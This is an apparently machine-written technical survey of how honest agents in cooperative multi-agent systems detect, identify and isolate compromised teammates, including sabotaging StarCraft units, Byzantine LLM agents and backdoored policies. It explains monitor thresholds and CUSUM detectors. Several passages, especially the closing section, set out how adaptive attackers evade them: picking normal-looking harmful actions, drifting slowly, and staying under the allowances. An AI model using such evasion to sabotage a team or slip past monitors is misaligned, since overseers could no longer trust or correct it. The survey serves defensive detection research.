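# Detecting and isolating compromised teammates in cooperative multi-agent systems

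## What a compromised teammate is and what defenders must do about it

A cooperative multi-agent system is a group of agents, such as programs or robots, that act separately toward a shared goal. Engineers use these systems to run traffic lights, vehicle fleets and power networks, and have recently begun building them from language models that divide a task among themselves. A *compromised agent* is a member whose actions or messages no longer follow its intended policy (the rule that turns what an agent has seen into what it does next), because it is faulty or an attacker controls it. An *honest agent* still follows its policy. Researchers study how honest agents can use behaviour alone to notice that something is wrong, identify the responsible member and keep the team working.

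Small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II are a standard test of such teams. On the 2s3z map, two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight up close, face an identical squad controlled by a script. A separate agent controls each of the team's five units. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) trained a team that won 99.8% of its battles, then replaced one Stalker's policy with one trained to make the team's reward as low as possible. With that change, the team won none of its 500 battles. The Stalker walked away from its teammates as soon as the battle began and hid until they were almost dead. Then it wandered towards the enemy and usually died as well.

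### The model of a cooperative team

The usual model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$\langle \mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, \Omega, O, R, \gamma \rangle .$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of agents and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states. At step $t$ the world is in state $s_t$, but agent $i$ receives only a local observation $o_t^i = O(s_t, i)$ from the set $\Omega$ of possible observations. The agent adds this observation to its history $\tau_t^i$ and picks an action $a_t^i$ according to its policy $\pi^i$. All agents act at once. Their joint action $a_t$, an element of $\mathcal{A}$, moves the world to a new state with the probabilities in $P$, and the whole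 team receives a single reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. Together, the agents aim to maximize the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

On 2s3z, a unit observes only the position, health and type of friends and enemies within a fixed sight range. It does not know what a teammate across the field is observing. The units also share a single reward, so a lost battle lowers it for all of them without showing which one was responsible.

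Most of these teams learn under one set of conditions and act under another. During training the algorithm can use the full state and everyone's actions, while after deployment each agent has only its own history. *Value decomposition* connects the two phases. The algorithm learns the team's expected return as a combination of one value function per agent, in the simplest case a plain sum:

$$Q_{\text{total}} = \sum_{i} Q_i(\tau^i, a^i).$$

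The sum is largest when every term is largest, so if each agent picks its own best action without consulting the others, together they choose the joint action with the highest predicted return. QMIX, the algorithm behind the StarCraft team above, replaces the sum with a learned mixing network whose total never falls when one agent's value rises, so picking actions separately still works.

It works only for honest teams, because an honest agent's values depend on its teammates being honest too. Suppose $Q_1$ gives 6 to attacking and 2 to retreating, while $Q_2$ gives 7 to covering fire and 4 to holding back. The agents attack and cover, for a predicted total of 13. If agent 1 retreats regardless, the predicted total is 2 + 7 = 9. But agent 2 learned the 7 in battles where agent 1 attacked, and covering fire may be worth close to nothing when nobody is attacking. Lin and colleagues found the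 same problem in QMIX, which assumes that every agent picks its best action when it estimates the joint value, and so mispredicts the team's reward when one of them does not.

### How an agent goes wrong

The simplest case is a breakdown, such as when a drone crashes or a unit stops moving. A damaged agent may also keep acting, but at random. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) groups these random actions with actions chosen by an adversary as "Byzantine failures", a term from distributed computing for failures in which a component may do anything. In the paper's model, every agent has a type, 0 or 1, and a policy other than the agent's own replaces the actions of each type 1 agent.

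An agent can also misbehave when its policy is intact but its observations are false. *BARD-MARL* (2026) includes experiments on a network of traffic signals in which some junctions receive inverted queue lengths, so a long line of cars looks short. These signals follow their policies correctly, but they still count as compromised because their actions differ from those the policies would choose given the true queue lengths.

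An attacker with direct control replaces a teammate's actions rather than altering its observations. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) models a harsh case in which a fixed, unknown group of members sees the team's planned joint action and may overwrite its own part just before execution. Where agents communicate, a compromised agent can do harm through its messages alone. For teams of language models, *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts an agent as Byzantine once it passes unreliable information to its neighbours, including wrong answers and inconsistent messages to different neighbours.

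The hardest case for defenders is the strategic traitor, an agent under hostile control that cooperates most of the time. In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues took over one marine in a team of three that normally won 95.5% of its battles. They altered only a quarter of its actions and left the rest as an honest marine would have chosen them. When the attackers had full knowledge of the team, their four attacks cut the win rate to between 18% and 32%. Without that knowledge, the attacks cut it to between 13.5% and about 53%. These were *fixed attackers*, which take no account of a detector. An *adaptive attacker* knows the detector, and its designer optimises it to do harm while staying below the detector's threshold.

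A teammate has almost no way to tell these cases apart. An *observer*, an honest agent judging another, can see only that agent's visible actions and any messages it sends. It cannot inspect the other agent's sensors or memory, or the communication channel where an attacker may be present. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, directly controlling the Stalker lowered the team's average reward by 10.65 points, from 20. Slightly falsifying the Stalker's observations while leaving its own policy in charge lowered the reward by 10.62 points, and the Stalker behaved in much the same way. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* states in its definition that honest agents cannot distinguish faulty members from hostile ones.

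Odd behaviour may even be correct. A unit that retreats may have seen an enemy that the observer cannot see, and Liu and colleagues warn that a deviating agent may only lack knowledge of its surroundings. The cause still matters for what comes next, because an attacker may change its behaviour when it is watched, which a broken motor does not do.

### Honest teams that coordinate badly

A team can also fail when no teammate is compromised. Two robots may each make the best choice by their own estimates, yet both head for the same landmark and leave another uncovered. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a *coordination failure* as one that arises from such incompatible choices and not from any single agent's inability to act well.

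Gross and colleagues sampled 25,000 episodes, each a complete run of the task, in each of four environments, without any attack. They counted an episode as a failure when the team's total reward fell more than two standard deviations below its average. Between 0% and 5.6% of episodes failed, depending on the environment and the training method. The cut-off explains part of this, since about 2% of a normal distribution lies that far below the mean, and the percentages don't measure how dangerous the failures were. Still, an alarm tied to the team's reward would sometimes go off when no agent was compromised. They also acknowledge that a defender cannot tell from a low reward whether one agent acted poorly or several agents chose incompatible actions.

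### How much one agent can cost

When Lin and colleagues published their StarCraft experiment in 2020, they knew of no earlier study of attacks on cooperative reinforcement learning. Their main result, in which the team went from almost always winning to always losing, is the usual evidence that a single agent can make a team lose. However, the team won only 3.4% of games when a Stalker acted at random and 1% when it always took the action it valued least, so learned sabotage could lower the win rate by only a few more percentage points.

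Lee and colleagues later ran a comparison that suggests a different reading of the result. They disabled one randomly chosen unit and measured how often the remaining team won. The table below shows the results for ordinary QMIX and for a team trained under simulated breakdowns of cooperation.

| Map | Units in team | QMIX, full team | QMIX, one unit disabled | Robustly trained team, one unit disabled |
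|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 | 96.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 3 | 99.2% | 5.2% | 93.5% |
| 2s3z | 5 | 97.6% | 0.0% | 81.7% |
| 8m | 8 | 92.8% | 13.3% | 87.0% |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 98.8% | 80.8% | 99.0% |
| MMM | 10 | 98.6% | 51.0% | 92.7% |

On 2s3z, the map used in the 2020 experiment, an ordinarily trained team loses every battle when one unit is merely absent. The zero win rate that Lin and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that the team had learned to depend on all five members, but weak evidence of how much harm malice adds. Four units could still win, since the robustly trained team won 81.7% of its battles with four. Larger teams suffered less on some maps, but size alone doesn't protect a team, as ordinary QMIX with seven of its eight marines won only about one battle in seven.

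A compromised agent can withdraw its own labour and also make its teammates less effective. In another task, Liu and colleagues had three agents spread out over three landmarks. The honest team covered 1.61 landmarks on average. When an attacker who knew the team's policies constantly controlled one agent, the average fell to between 0.49 and 0.57. The team lost more than one landmark, and one agent can hardly have been covering more than one, so the honest agents must have done worse too. In recordings of the episodes, for example, the compromised agent left a landmark just before a teammate arrived, and the teammate then stood between two empty landmarks for the rest of the episode.

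A compromised teammate does much less damage in some tasks than in others. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), groups of language models discussed how to rank items for survival on the Moon or at sea, and performance barely dropped when one member was instructed to sabotage the result. The proposed explanation is that discussion dilutes opinions far from the group's, which limits the influence of saboteurs but also of experts. A team in battle often can't compensate in this way when one member leaves a gap in its line.

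It is unclear how far these results generalize beyond StarCraft maps and toy navigation tasks. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test so far, with 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks in which agents controlled pairs of robotic hands, swarms of quadrotors, traffic and power grid voltage. The researchers trained each team without disturbances and then exposed it to thirteen kinds: six that falsified observations, six that altered actions and one that changed the environment, for example the mass of an object. The observation and action disturbances had random, short-sighted and learned versions, each applied either mildly to all agents or more strongly to one. For every case the researchers measured *robustness*, the return during the disturbance, and *resilience*, the return after it ends,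 starting from the state the team was left in.

Under mild disturbances, teams that cooperated better also tended to be more robust. The link weakened as the damage grew. More important for anyone who wants to defend a team, robustness did not carry over from one kind of trouble to another. Teams that coped well with altered actions did not reliably cope with false observations, and resistance to a small disturbance of everyone gave no assurance against a large disturbance of one agent. A defence that passes a test with random actions has passed only that test. (The study also compares training choices, which bear on how to build a team that withstands a traitor.)

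The single-agent results need some care because the main text describes altered actions as replacing the agent's policy with a weight of 0.2, whereas the appendix has the learned worst-case policy in control all the time. The study is therefore better evidence about which kinds of robustness occur together than about how much harm a teammate does when it is compromised the whole time.

### What the defenders have to do

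*Detection* means noticing that something is wrong, and *identification* means finding the agent responsible. Identification can fail even when detection succeeds. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe an episode with five agents in which they disturbed agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. Their monitor, which checks how unstable each agent's policy has become, raised its first alarm at step 7. The detection was quick and correct, but the monitor flagged agent 1, an honest agent that had reacted strongly to the disturbance upstream, while agent 3 still looked fairly stable.

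Across two environments and two learning algorithms, the first alarm correctly identified the source of the failure in 84.0–99.1% of cases. Then tracing influence backwards through the team raised this to 88.2–99.4%. The method assumes that each failure has a single source. It also needs the value functions from training and information about the whole team, so it is better suited to engineers investigating a failure afterwards than to robots in the field.

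*Isolation* means cutting off the compromised agent's influence, for instance by ignoring its messages or removing it from the team. This can harm the team as much as the attack does. The result for 2s3z with one unit disabled also roughly indicates the harm from expelling a unit, because an ordinary team that correctly identified and removed its compromised member would have four members and no experience of fighting with four. If it removed an honest unit by mistake, it would have three honest members and the compromised one. Isolation therefore helps only if the remaining agents can still do the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) suggests that training can prepare them for this. In simulations that began with five data-collecting drones, the success rate of a policy trained with a fixed team fell sharply as drones became more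 likely to fail mid-task, while a policy trained with teams of varying size kept a high success rate.

The remaining option is *tolerance without identification*, in which the team acts to limit the damage whichever agent is compromised. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, the learning algorithm never identifies the compromised members or the actions they took in place of their assigned ones. The robustly trained StarCraft teams also take this approach. It avoids the risk of expelling an honest agent, but the compromised agent stays in the team and can keep trying to do damage.

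### Measuring a detector

Most detectors turn behaviour into a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. One example is a *normality score*, which measures how well a teammate's actions fit an observer's predictions. The *true positive rate* is the share of attacked episodes in which the detector raises an alarm, and the *false positive rate* is the share of unattacked episodes in which it does.

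For example, a detector might score ten episodes, with higher scores being more suspicious. The five attacked episodes score 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3, and the five unattacked ones score 6, 4, 2, 2 and 1. A threshold of 6.5 catches three of the five attacks with no false alarms, so the detection rate is 0.6 and the false-alarm rate is 0. Lowering the threshold to 4.5 catches a fourth attack but adds one false alarm, which raises the rates to 0.8 and 0.2. Catching all five attacks would produce at least two false alarms.

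The *AUC* is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked episode scores higher than a randomly chosen unattacked one, with ties counting half. In the example, the attacked episode scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

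The AUC does not account for how common attacks are. If attackers strike 10 episodes in 1,000, a detector with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 raises 8 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so about 4% of its alarms are real. The AUC also does not show where to set the threshold. *BARD-MARL* uses the AUC to judge how well detectors rank agents by suspicion, but its experiments gave the detectors the share of compromised agents, which a team in the field would not know, and the detectors flagged that many agents.

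Finally, *time to detection* is the number of steps from the start of an attack to the first alarm. Suppose the attacks in the example begin at step 10, and the lower threshold catches four of them, at steps 14, 18, 22 and 40. The delays are 4, 8, 12 and 30 steps, which average 13.5. This average excludes the attack that was never detected. If the battle ended by step 35, the alarm at step 40 came too late to help the team, but it still counts as a true positive.

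## Abnormal behaviour: comparing a teammate's actions with a prediction

To judge whether an action is abnormal, an observer needs some idea of what an honest teammate would have done. Engineers can rarely write rules for this, because a trained team's tactics are spread through the weights of its neural networks. Most behavioural detectors therefore learn from recordings of honest play. They predict a teammate's next action and measure how far the actual action differs from it.

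In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kazari, Shereen and Dán gave every agent a detector of this kind that uses only the agent's own observations. It handles discrete actions, where an agent picks from a short list of options, such as moving north or attacking a particular enemy. In 2025 they published a version for continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies to a joint.

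### Scoring a teammate's actions

Once the team has finished learning and its policies no longer change, it plays another 20,000 episodes without an attacker, during which each observer trains one predictor per teammate. The predictor is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It takes in the observer's own history and gives a probability for every action the teammate could take next. The observer needs to see the teammate's actions but does not need to know what the teammate observes.

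After deployment, the observer compares the action $a_t$ that the teammate took with the action it thought most likely:

$$z_t = \log \frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)}.$$

This is the normality score for a single step. It is 0 when the teammate does what the observer most expected, and negative otherwise.

Suppose the observer expects a teammate to attack with probability 0.6, advance with probability 0.3 and retreat with probability 0.1. Attacking scores 0, advancing scores log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69, and retreating scores log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. If the prediction is right, an honest teammate's average score over many such steps is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × (−0.69) + 0.1 × (−1.79), or about −0.39. A teammate acting at random averages −0.83, and one that always retreats averages −1.79.

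Dividing by the largest probability accounts for the observer's uncertainty. If five actions are equally likely, each has a log probability of −1.61, so without the division even an honest teammate would look suspicious. With the division, every action scores 0, and the step counts neither for nor against the teammate.

One unlikely action proves little, since the honest teammate in the example retreats one time in ten. The observer therefore averages the score over a window of the last $w$ steps,

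$$c_t = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t} z_l ,$$

and raises an alarm when $c_t$ falls below a threshold $\beta$. Until $w$ steps have passed, it averages over the steps so far.

The length of the window affects both the false alarm rate and the speed of detection. With a threshold of −1 and a window of one step, every honest retreat in the example sets off an alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 steps is 88%. With a window of ten steps, a teammate that has averaged −0.39 and then starts retreating constantly crosses the threshold after five steps. If the average instead covers the whole episode and the attack starts after step 50, crossing takes 39 steps because the retreats must first outweigh the long honest stretch. Very short windows can also slow detection. They make the average so noisy that only a very low threshold keeps false alarms rare, and Kazari and colleagues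 found that such a threshold delayed detection in StarCraft.

The score has two weaknesses that the later version addresses. First, it penalises surprising actions but not suspiciously predictable behaviour. A teammate that always attacks gets a perfect 0, even though an honest one would attack only 60% of the time. Second, the same threshold applies in every situation, although an honest teammate's average score varies. The average is −0.39 when the action probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, −0.29 when they are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and 0 when all actions are equally likely.

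### Results with discrete actions

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector on four tasks. Two were battles on the StarCraft maps 2s3z and MMM. The others were Tag, in which three agents chase a prey, and Level-Based Foraging, in which five agents collect four food items on an eight-by-eight grid. One fixed attacker replaced the victim's actions with those of a policy trained to minimise the team's reward. Another kept the victim's policy but falsified its observations, using the method of Lin and colleagues. Kazari and colleagues ran 400 episodes per attack and counted an attack as detected once any other agent raised an alarm. The table gives the AUC for scores averaged over the whole episode.

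| Task | Agents | Replaced actions | Falsified observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft 2s3z | 5 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft MMM | 10 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Tag | 3 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 5 | 0.979 | 0.873 |

Detection is easiest in StarCraft because a unit has more than ten actions and the predictor assigns very low probability to some of them. A saboteur that ignores the detector soon picks one of these. Tag has only five actions, and during the first few steps the predictor assigns them all about the same probability, so the scores stay near 0 whether or not the agent is compromised.

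Detection was also fast in StarCraft. On MMM, where a battle can last 150 steps, the detector caught both attacks in fewer than 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms. When the attack began at a random point in the first half of the battle, detection took about 20 steps or fewer. In Tag, detection took a larger share of the 25-step episode. The researchers counted an undetected attack as running to the end of the episode, so misses lengthen these averages.

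These are good results, but the test was easier than what a deployed team faces, because the researchers picked the victim in advance and varied the thresholds of only the agents watching it. A deployed team has to watch every agent. On MMM, nine observers watch each agent, which makes 90 pairs of observer and teammate, each with its own predictor and chance of a false alarm. If each pair independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per episode, nine pairs would raise at least one in 0.9% of honest episodes, and 90 pairs would do so in 8.6%.

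Identification is less certain than detection for a similar reason. The predictors were trained only on honest play, and an attack pushes the honest agents into situations that rarely occur in it. An honest unit whose partner has deserted may therefore look abnormal too. Neither the 2023 paper nor its successor reports how often observers flag an honest teammate during an attack. Shefin and colleagues observed this mistake with their monitor, though it works on a different principle.

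### A Gaussian prediction for continuous actions

A list of probabilities no longer works when an action is a point in a continuous space. Engineers could divide each dimension into intervals, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Three intervals in each of nine dimensions give 19,683 possible actions. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) instead uses a network that predicts a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which is a bell curve in several dimensions. Its mean $\mu_t$ is the action the observer most expects, and its covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$ describes how much each component of the action varies and how the components vary together. In nine dimensions, the network needs to output only 54 numbers.

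The score keeps its form, with probability density in place of probability. A Gaussian density peaks at its mean, so most of the formula cancels and leaves

$$z_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_t-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} (a_t-\mu_t).$$

This is minus half the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an action lies from the mean in units of the expected spread. A deviation of 0.2 is large for a joint that normally moves by 0.05 and small for one that normally moves by 1.

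The covariances matter as well. Suppose an action has two components, each with mean 0 and variance 1, that usually move together, with a correlation of 0.9. The action (1, 1) scores −0.53, but (1, −1) scores −10 because its components moved in opposite directions. A detector that treated the components as independent would score both actions −1, the average for honest play. Kazari and colleagues tried this simplification, and in Tag the AUC against random actions fell from 0.84 to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

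The Gaussian form also makes the honest average the same in every situation. If the prediction is right, rescaling $a_t - \mu_t$ by the inverse square root of $\Sigma_t$ gives $d$ independent standard normal variables $x_1, \dots, x_d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the action. The score is then

$$z_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2).$$

Each $x_k^2$ has mean 1 and variance 2, so the score has mean $-d/2$ and variance $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 2d = d/2$. With four dimensions, an honest teammate's score has mean −2 and variance 2 (a standard deviation of about 1.41), whether the observer's predictions are vague or precise. The observer can then detect a compromised teammate by looking for a shift in this mean.

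### Adding up small deviations

*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, is a procedure from 1954 for detecting such a shift. It keeps a running total of deviations and raises an alarm when the total grows too large. The 2025 detector keeps two totals, one for scores that are too low and one for scores that are too high:

$$C_t^- = \max\left\{0,\; C_{t-1}^- + \frac{m - z_t}{\sigma} - k\right\}, \qquad C_t^+ = \max\left\{0,\; C_{t-1}^+ + \frac{z_t - m}{\sigma} - k\right\}.$$

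Here $m = -d/2$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{d/2}$ are the mean and standard deviation for an honest teammate, and both totals start at 0. The constant $k$ is an allowance subtracted at every step to keep ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. The observer flags the teammate when either total passes its threshold.

The table below gives the results for $d = 4$, an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 10, for teammates whose score stays constant.

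| Teammate's behaviour | Score per step | Growth per step | Alarm after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations off in each of four uncorrelated components | −8 | $C^-$: 3.74 | 3 steps |
| Moderately off | −3.5 | $C^-$: 0.56 | 18 steps |
| Slightly off | −2.6 | none | never |
| Always exactly the predicted mean | 0 | $C^+$: 0.91 | 11 steps |

The 2023 score could not catch the agent in the last row, which never departs from the prediction, whereas the honest teammate's actions vary. CUSUM also deals with the late attack that took 39 steps to outweigh an honest start, because neither total can fall below zero and a teammate therefore cannot build up credit by behaving well for a long time. The drawback of the allowance is that sufficiently small deviations never accumulate, as the third row shows.

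CUSUM is provably the best rule when successive measurements are independent. In a game, each action affects what happens next, so successive scores are not independent, and Kazari and colleagues rely on experiments rather than on the theorem.

### Results with continuous actions

The researchers used four simulated tasks. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package together, and in Pistonball, ten pistons push a ball across the screen. Agents in both tasks watch only their immediate neighbours. The third task is Tag again, this time with continuous movement. In World Comm, four agents pursue a fifth that can hide in forests. The victim is the leader, which directs the others.

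The researchers ran 500 episodes for each attack and 500 without an attack. The most harmful fixed attacker was again a policy trained to minimise the team's reward. A second attacker chose actions at random, and a third shifted each of the victim's own actions slightly in the direction that lowered its estimated value. The table gives the AUC of the Gaussian detector, then that of the 2023 method applied to actions divided into intervals.

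| Task | Action dimensions | Trained sabotage | Random actions | Small nudges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 4 | 0.996 / 0.972 | 0.995 / 0.855 | 0.674 / 0.566 |
| Tag | 5 | 0.993 / 0.948 | 0.843 / 0.893 | 0.653 / 0.858 |
| World Comm | 9 | 0.995 / 0.821 | 0.677 / 0.713 | 0.884 / 0.913 |
| Pistonball | 1 | 0.999 / 0.758 | 0.997 / 0.970 | 0.581 / 0.554 |

The Gaussian detector is nearly perfect against trained sabotage in every environment tested, and it improves most on the older method in World Comm and Pistonball. It detected this attack in fewer than five steps on average at a very low false positive rate, and almost immediately in Multiwalker. Unlike the 2023 figures, these averages exclude undetected attacks.

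In Tag and World Comm, the newer method did worse than the older one against the weaker attacks, both random actions and small nudges. The paper suggests that a slight change can push an action into a different interval while hardly changing its Gaussian score, which would explain the result for nudges but not obviously for random actions. Detection failed most clearly against random actions in World Comm, where the AUC was 0.677, although the attack reduced the team's reward by about two thirds as much as trained sabotage did. The paper's explanation is that the victim's normal behaviour may resemble the attack. The forests may also contribute, since agents that cannot see the leader's surroundings can only make vague predictions about it, but the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

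CUSUM helped mainly against random actions. When the researchers replaced it with the older window average, the AUC against trained sabotage stayed at 0.97 or higher in every task, but against random actions in Multiwalker it dropped from 0.995 to 0.68. In the same test, raising CUSUM's allowance from 0.5 to 1 cut the AUC from 0.99 to 0.55. The researchers varied the allowance by task, from 0.05 in Pistonball to 0.75 in Tag, but a defender who has never seen the attack would have to choose one without knowing which works.

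They also tried a detector in which each agent looks for anomalies in its own observations, because a teammate's sabotage should eventually change what every agent sees. This worked far worse than monitoring the teammate's actions directly, with an AUC of 0.61 against trained sabotage in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag.

Training a separate predictor for every pair of agents takes a lot of computation in large teams, so the researchers trained one predictor for each watched agent, shared by all its observers. The AUC stayed between 0.994 and 0.999 against trained sabotage and changed by less than 0.04 in either direction against random actions. Observers can share a predictor only if their observations have the same size and roughly the same layout, which may not be the case in a team of different kinds of robots.

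The other test had two compromised agents at once, in Multiwalker and Pistonball, and counted an attack as detected only when the observers had flagged both. The AUC was at least 0.997 against trained sabotage and at least 0.983 against random actions. In principle, the number of compromised agents should not matter much, because each predictor learns from one teammate's honest behaviour. But the detector already caught random actions almost every time in these two tasks. In Tag, two compromised pursuers would leave only one honest agent to monitor them.

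### Other ways to define normal

*LSTM-Based Anomalous Behavior Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lischke, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that combined two LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. The first was trained on equal numbers of honest and attacked steps to tell them apart. Steps that it classified as normal went to the second, which predicted each agent's action and flagged any action with a predicted probability below 10%, or 5% in StarCraft. Both networks received the whole team's observations and actions, so the method needs a central monitor.

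The detector found between 83% and 99% of the altered actions. But when the attacker altered only a quarter of the victim's actions, precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was between 28% and 39% in five of six tests, so most alarms in those tests were false. The researchers attribute this to training the detector on data in which half the steps were attacks and testing it on data with fewer attacks. A deployed team would face even fewer attacks, which would lower precision further.

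The Gaussian and discrete detectors don't need examples of attacks, but they still need thousands of episodes of honest play from the particular team. *BARD-MARL* instead compares the agents, which are traffic signals, with each other. It sorts all their observations into eight kinds of situation and draws a graph for each signal, showing which actions it takes in which situations and what it does next. An algorithm then picks out the signals whose graphs are unlike the rest. One variant also uses how strongly the signals' learned communication policy links them to their neighbours.

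On a grid of 100 junctions, this combined variant had an average AUC of 0.905 against signals stuck on one phase and 0.889 against signals that coordinated on the same phase. Its average was only 0.571 against inverted queue lengths and 0.541 against random sensor noise. On a grid of 25 junctions, its averages for all four attacks were between 0.49 and 0.64. A stuck signal leaves an unusually simple graph, but a signal with false data still follows its policy, so its graph looks much like any other. Comparing peers also assumes that they do similar jobs. On MMM, the team's single medical transport would stand out among the marines even if it was behaving normally.

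Someone who can inspect an agent's policy has more information than a teammate does. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and triggers later. At each step it takes the probability that the policy gives each action, subtracts its average in clean runs, divides by its standard deviation, and adds up half the squares. Apart from the sign, this score has the same form as the Gaussian score for independent components, but it uses the policy's action probabilities instead of the action taken. Backdoored agents' scores were more widely scattered than clean agents' scores in Atari games but abnormally concentrated in a simulated sumo match, which supports watching for deviations in both directions.

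Observers can also use information about which agents communicate with each other. *Real-Time Threat Classification in Multi-Agent Systems via Topology-Coupled Hidden Markov Models* (2026) feeds the differences between expected and measured behaviour into a hidden Markov model. This kind of model infers an unseen condition, such as being under attack, from a series of noisy measurements. The probability that an agent changes condition depends on the agents it communicates with. In simulations of a seven-agent network, this method had better precision and recall than judging each agent separately. For teams of language models, *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) compares the models' internal activations with a normal baseline.

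### When honest behaviour looks abnormal

All of these detectors flag behaviour that differs from a baseline, and honest teammates can differ from it too.

The most obvious case is a teammate that keeps learning. Kazari and colleagues train their predictors only after the policies have stopped changing, so a teammate that later finds a better tactic will look compromised until someone retrains the predictors. Yu and colleagues likewise warn that their baseline may need recalibration when a policy is updated or the opponents change. The baseline could instead follow the agent's recent behaviour, but an attacker could then avoid detection by changing its behaviour gradually. Suppose the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards the agent's latest behaviour at each step, and the attacker shifts that behaviour by 0.01 per step. The gap between them levels off at 0.1. After 200 steps the agent's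 behaviour has moved by 2, twenty times that gap. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) proves more generally that monitoring agents that learn requires an adaptive baseline, and that an adversary that defects slowly enough can evade one.

Because the predictors model particular policies, replacing a teammate also causes difficulty. The new robot may be as competent as its predecessor but have different habits, such as passing on the right instead of the left. The score cannot distinguish an unfamiliar style from a hostile one, so a team that often changes members would have to record honest play with each newcomer before judging its behaviour. The published tests do not include a replacement with different habits.

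Even one unchanging teammate may have several good ways to act. The discrete detector can handle this at a single step by giving two actions equal probability, so that both score 0. A single Gaussian cannot, because it has only one peak. Suppose a robot avoids an obstacle by steering to −1 or +1, each half the time. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1, so both normal actions score −0.5, while steering straight into the obstacle scores 0, the maximum. CUSUM's upper total would rise if the robot kept steering straight, but the robot might hit the obstacle within a step or two.

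Kazari and colleagues acknowledge the problem and check their Gaussian assumption by comparing the average honest score with $-d/2$. The two were close in every task, for example −2.010 against −2 in Multiwalker. This is only weak support for the assumption, because any distribution with the predicted mean and covariance gives an average of $-d/2$. The variance of the score would be more informative. It should be 0.5 for a one-dimensional Gaussian, but it is close to 0 in the steering example, where the average is exactly $-d/2$.

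Whole sequences of actions raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *OIL-AD*, Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate recorded journeys by single agents and derived two measures from it: how much worse each action was than the best one available, and how steadily the agent's situation improved over time, as it should for an agent approaching its goal. Their F1 score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of anomalies found, and is 100% for a perfect detector. It was 98% or higher for a simulated lunar lander with one goal, 80% for taxis in Chengdu with three possible destinations, and between 40% and 46% for ships off the Australian coast, which could be heading almost anywhere.

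The number of legitimate goals probably explains much of the weaker performance on ships, but the datasets also differed in other ways. The ships' data were noisier than the simulated lander's, no roads constrained their routes, and the network had 1,291 training journeys for ships, compared with 6,023 for taxis and 8,000 for the lander. The detectors that Wang and colleagues used for comparison did even worse on the ships, with an F1 of at most 31%, so the difficulty isn't specific to one method.

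Finally, an observer may see too little to make a useful prediction. If it knows nothing about a teammate's surroundings, it can only predict that almost anything could happen, so almost any action will look normal. Kazari and colleagues give this as one of two possible reasons for the limits of their detector, which did worst in Level-Based Foraging. Agents whose observations have too little in common, they argue, cannot be expected to notice anomalies in each other's behaviour. More training would not help, because the missing information never reaches the observer. Their 2025 paper suggests a central monitor for such cases, which would again require collecting every agent's observations in one place.

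## Attackers trained against the detector

The detectors achieved their best results, such as the AUC of 1.000 on both StarCraft maps, against fixed attackers, which train only to lower the team's reward. That training doesn't discourage actions that would surprise an observer. When several actions do similar harm, an adaptive attacker can choose the one that looks most normal.

In the earlier example of a teammate that usually attacks, an advance scores −0.69 and a retreat −1.79. If constant retreat lowers the team's score by 10 points and constant advance lowers it by 8, an adaptive attacker that advances at every step does 80% as much damage as a fixed attacker that retreats at every step. With a threshold of −1, however, the detector catches only the fixed attacker. The defender could catch both by raising the threshold to −0.6, but honest teammates would then set off more false alarms.

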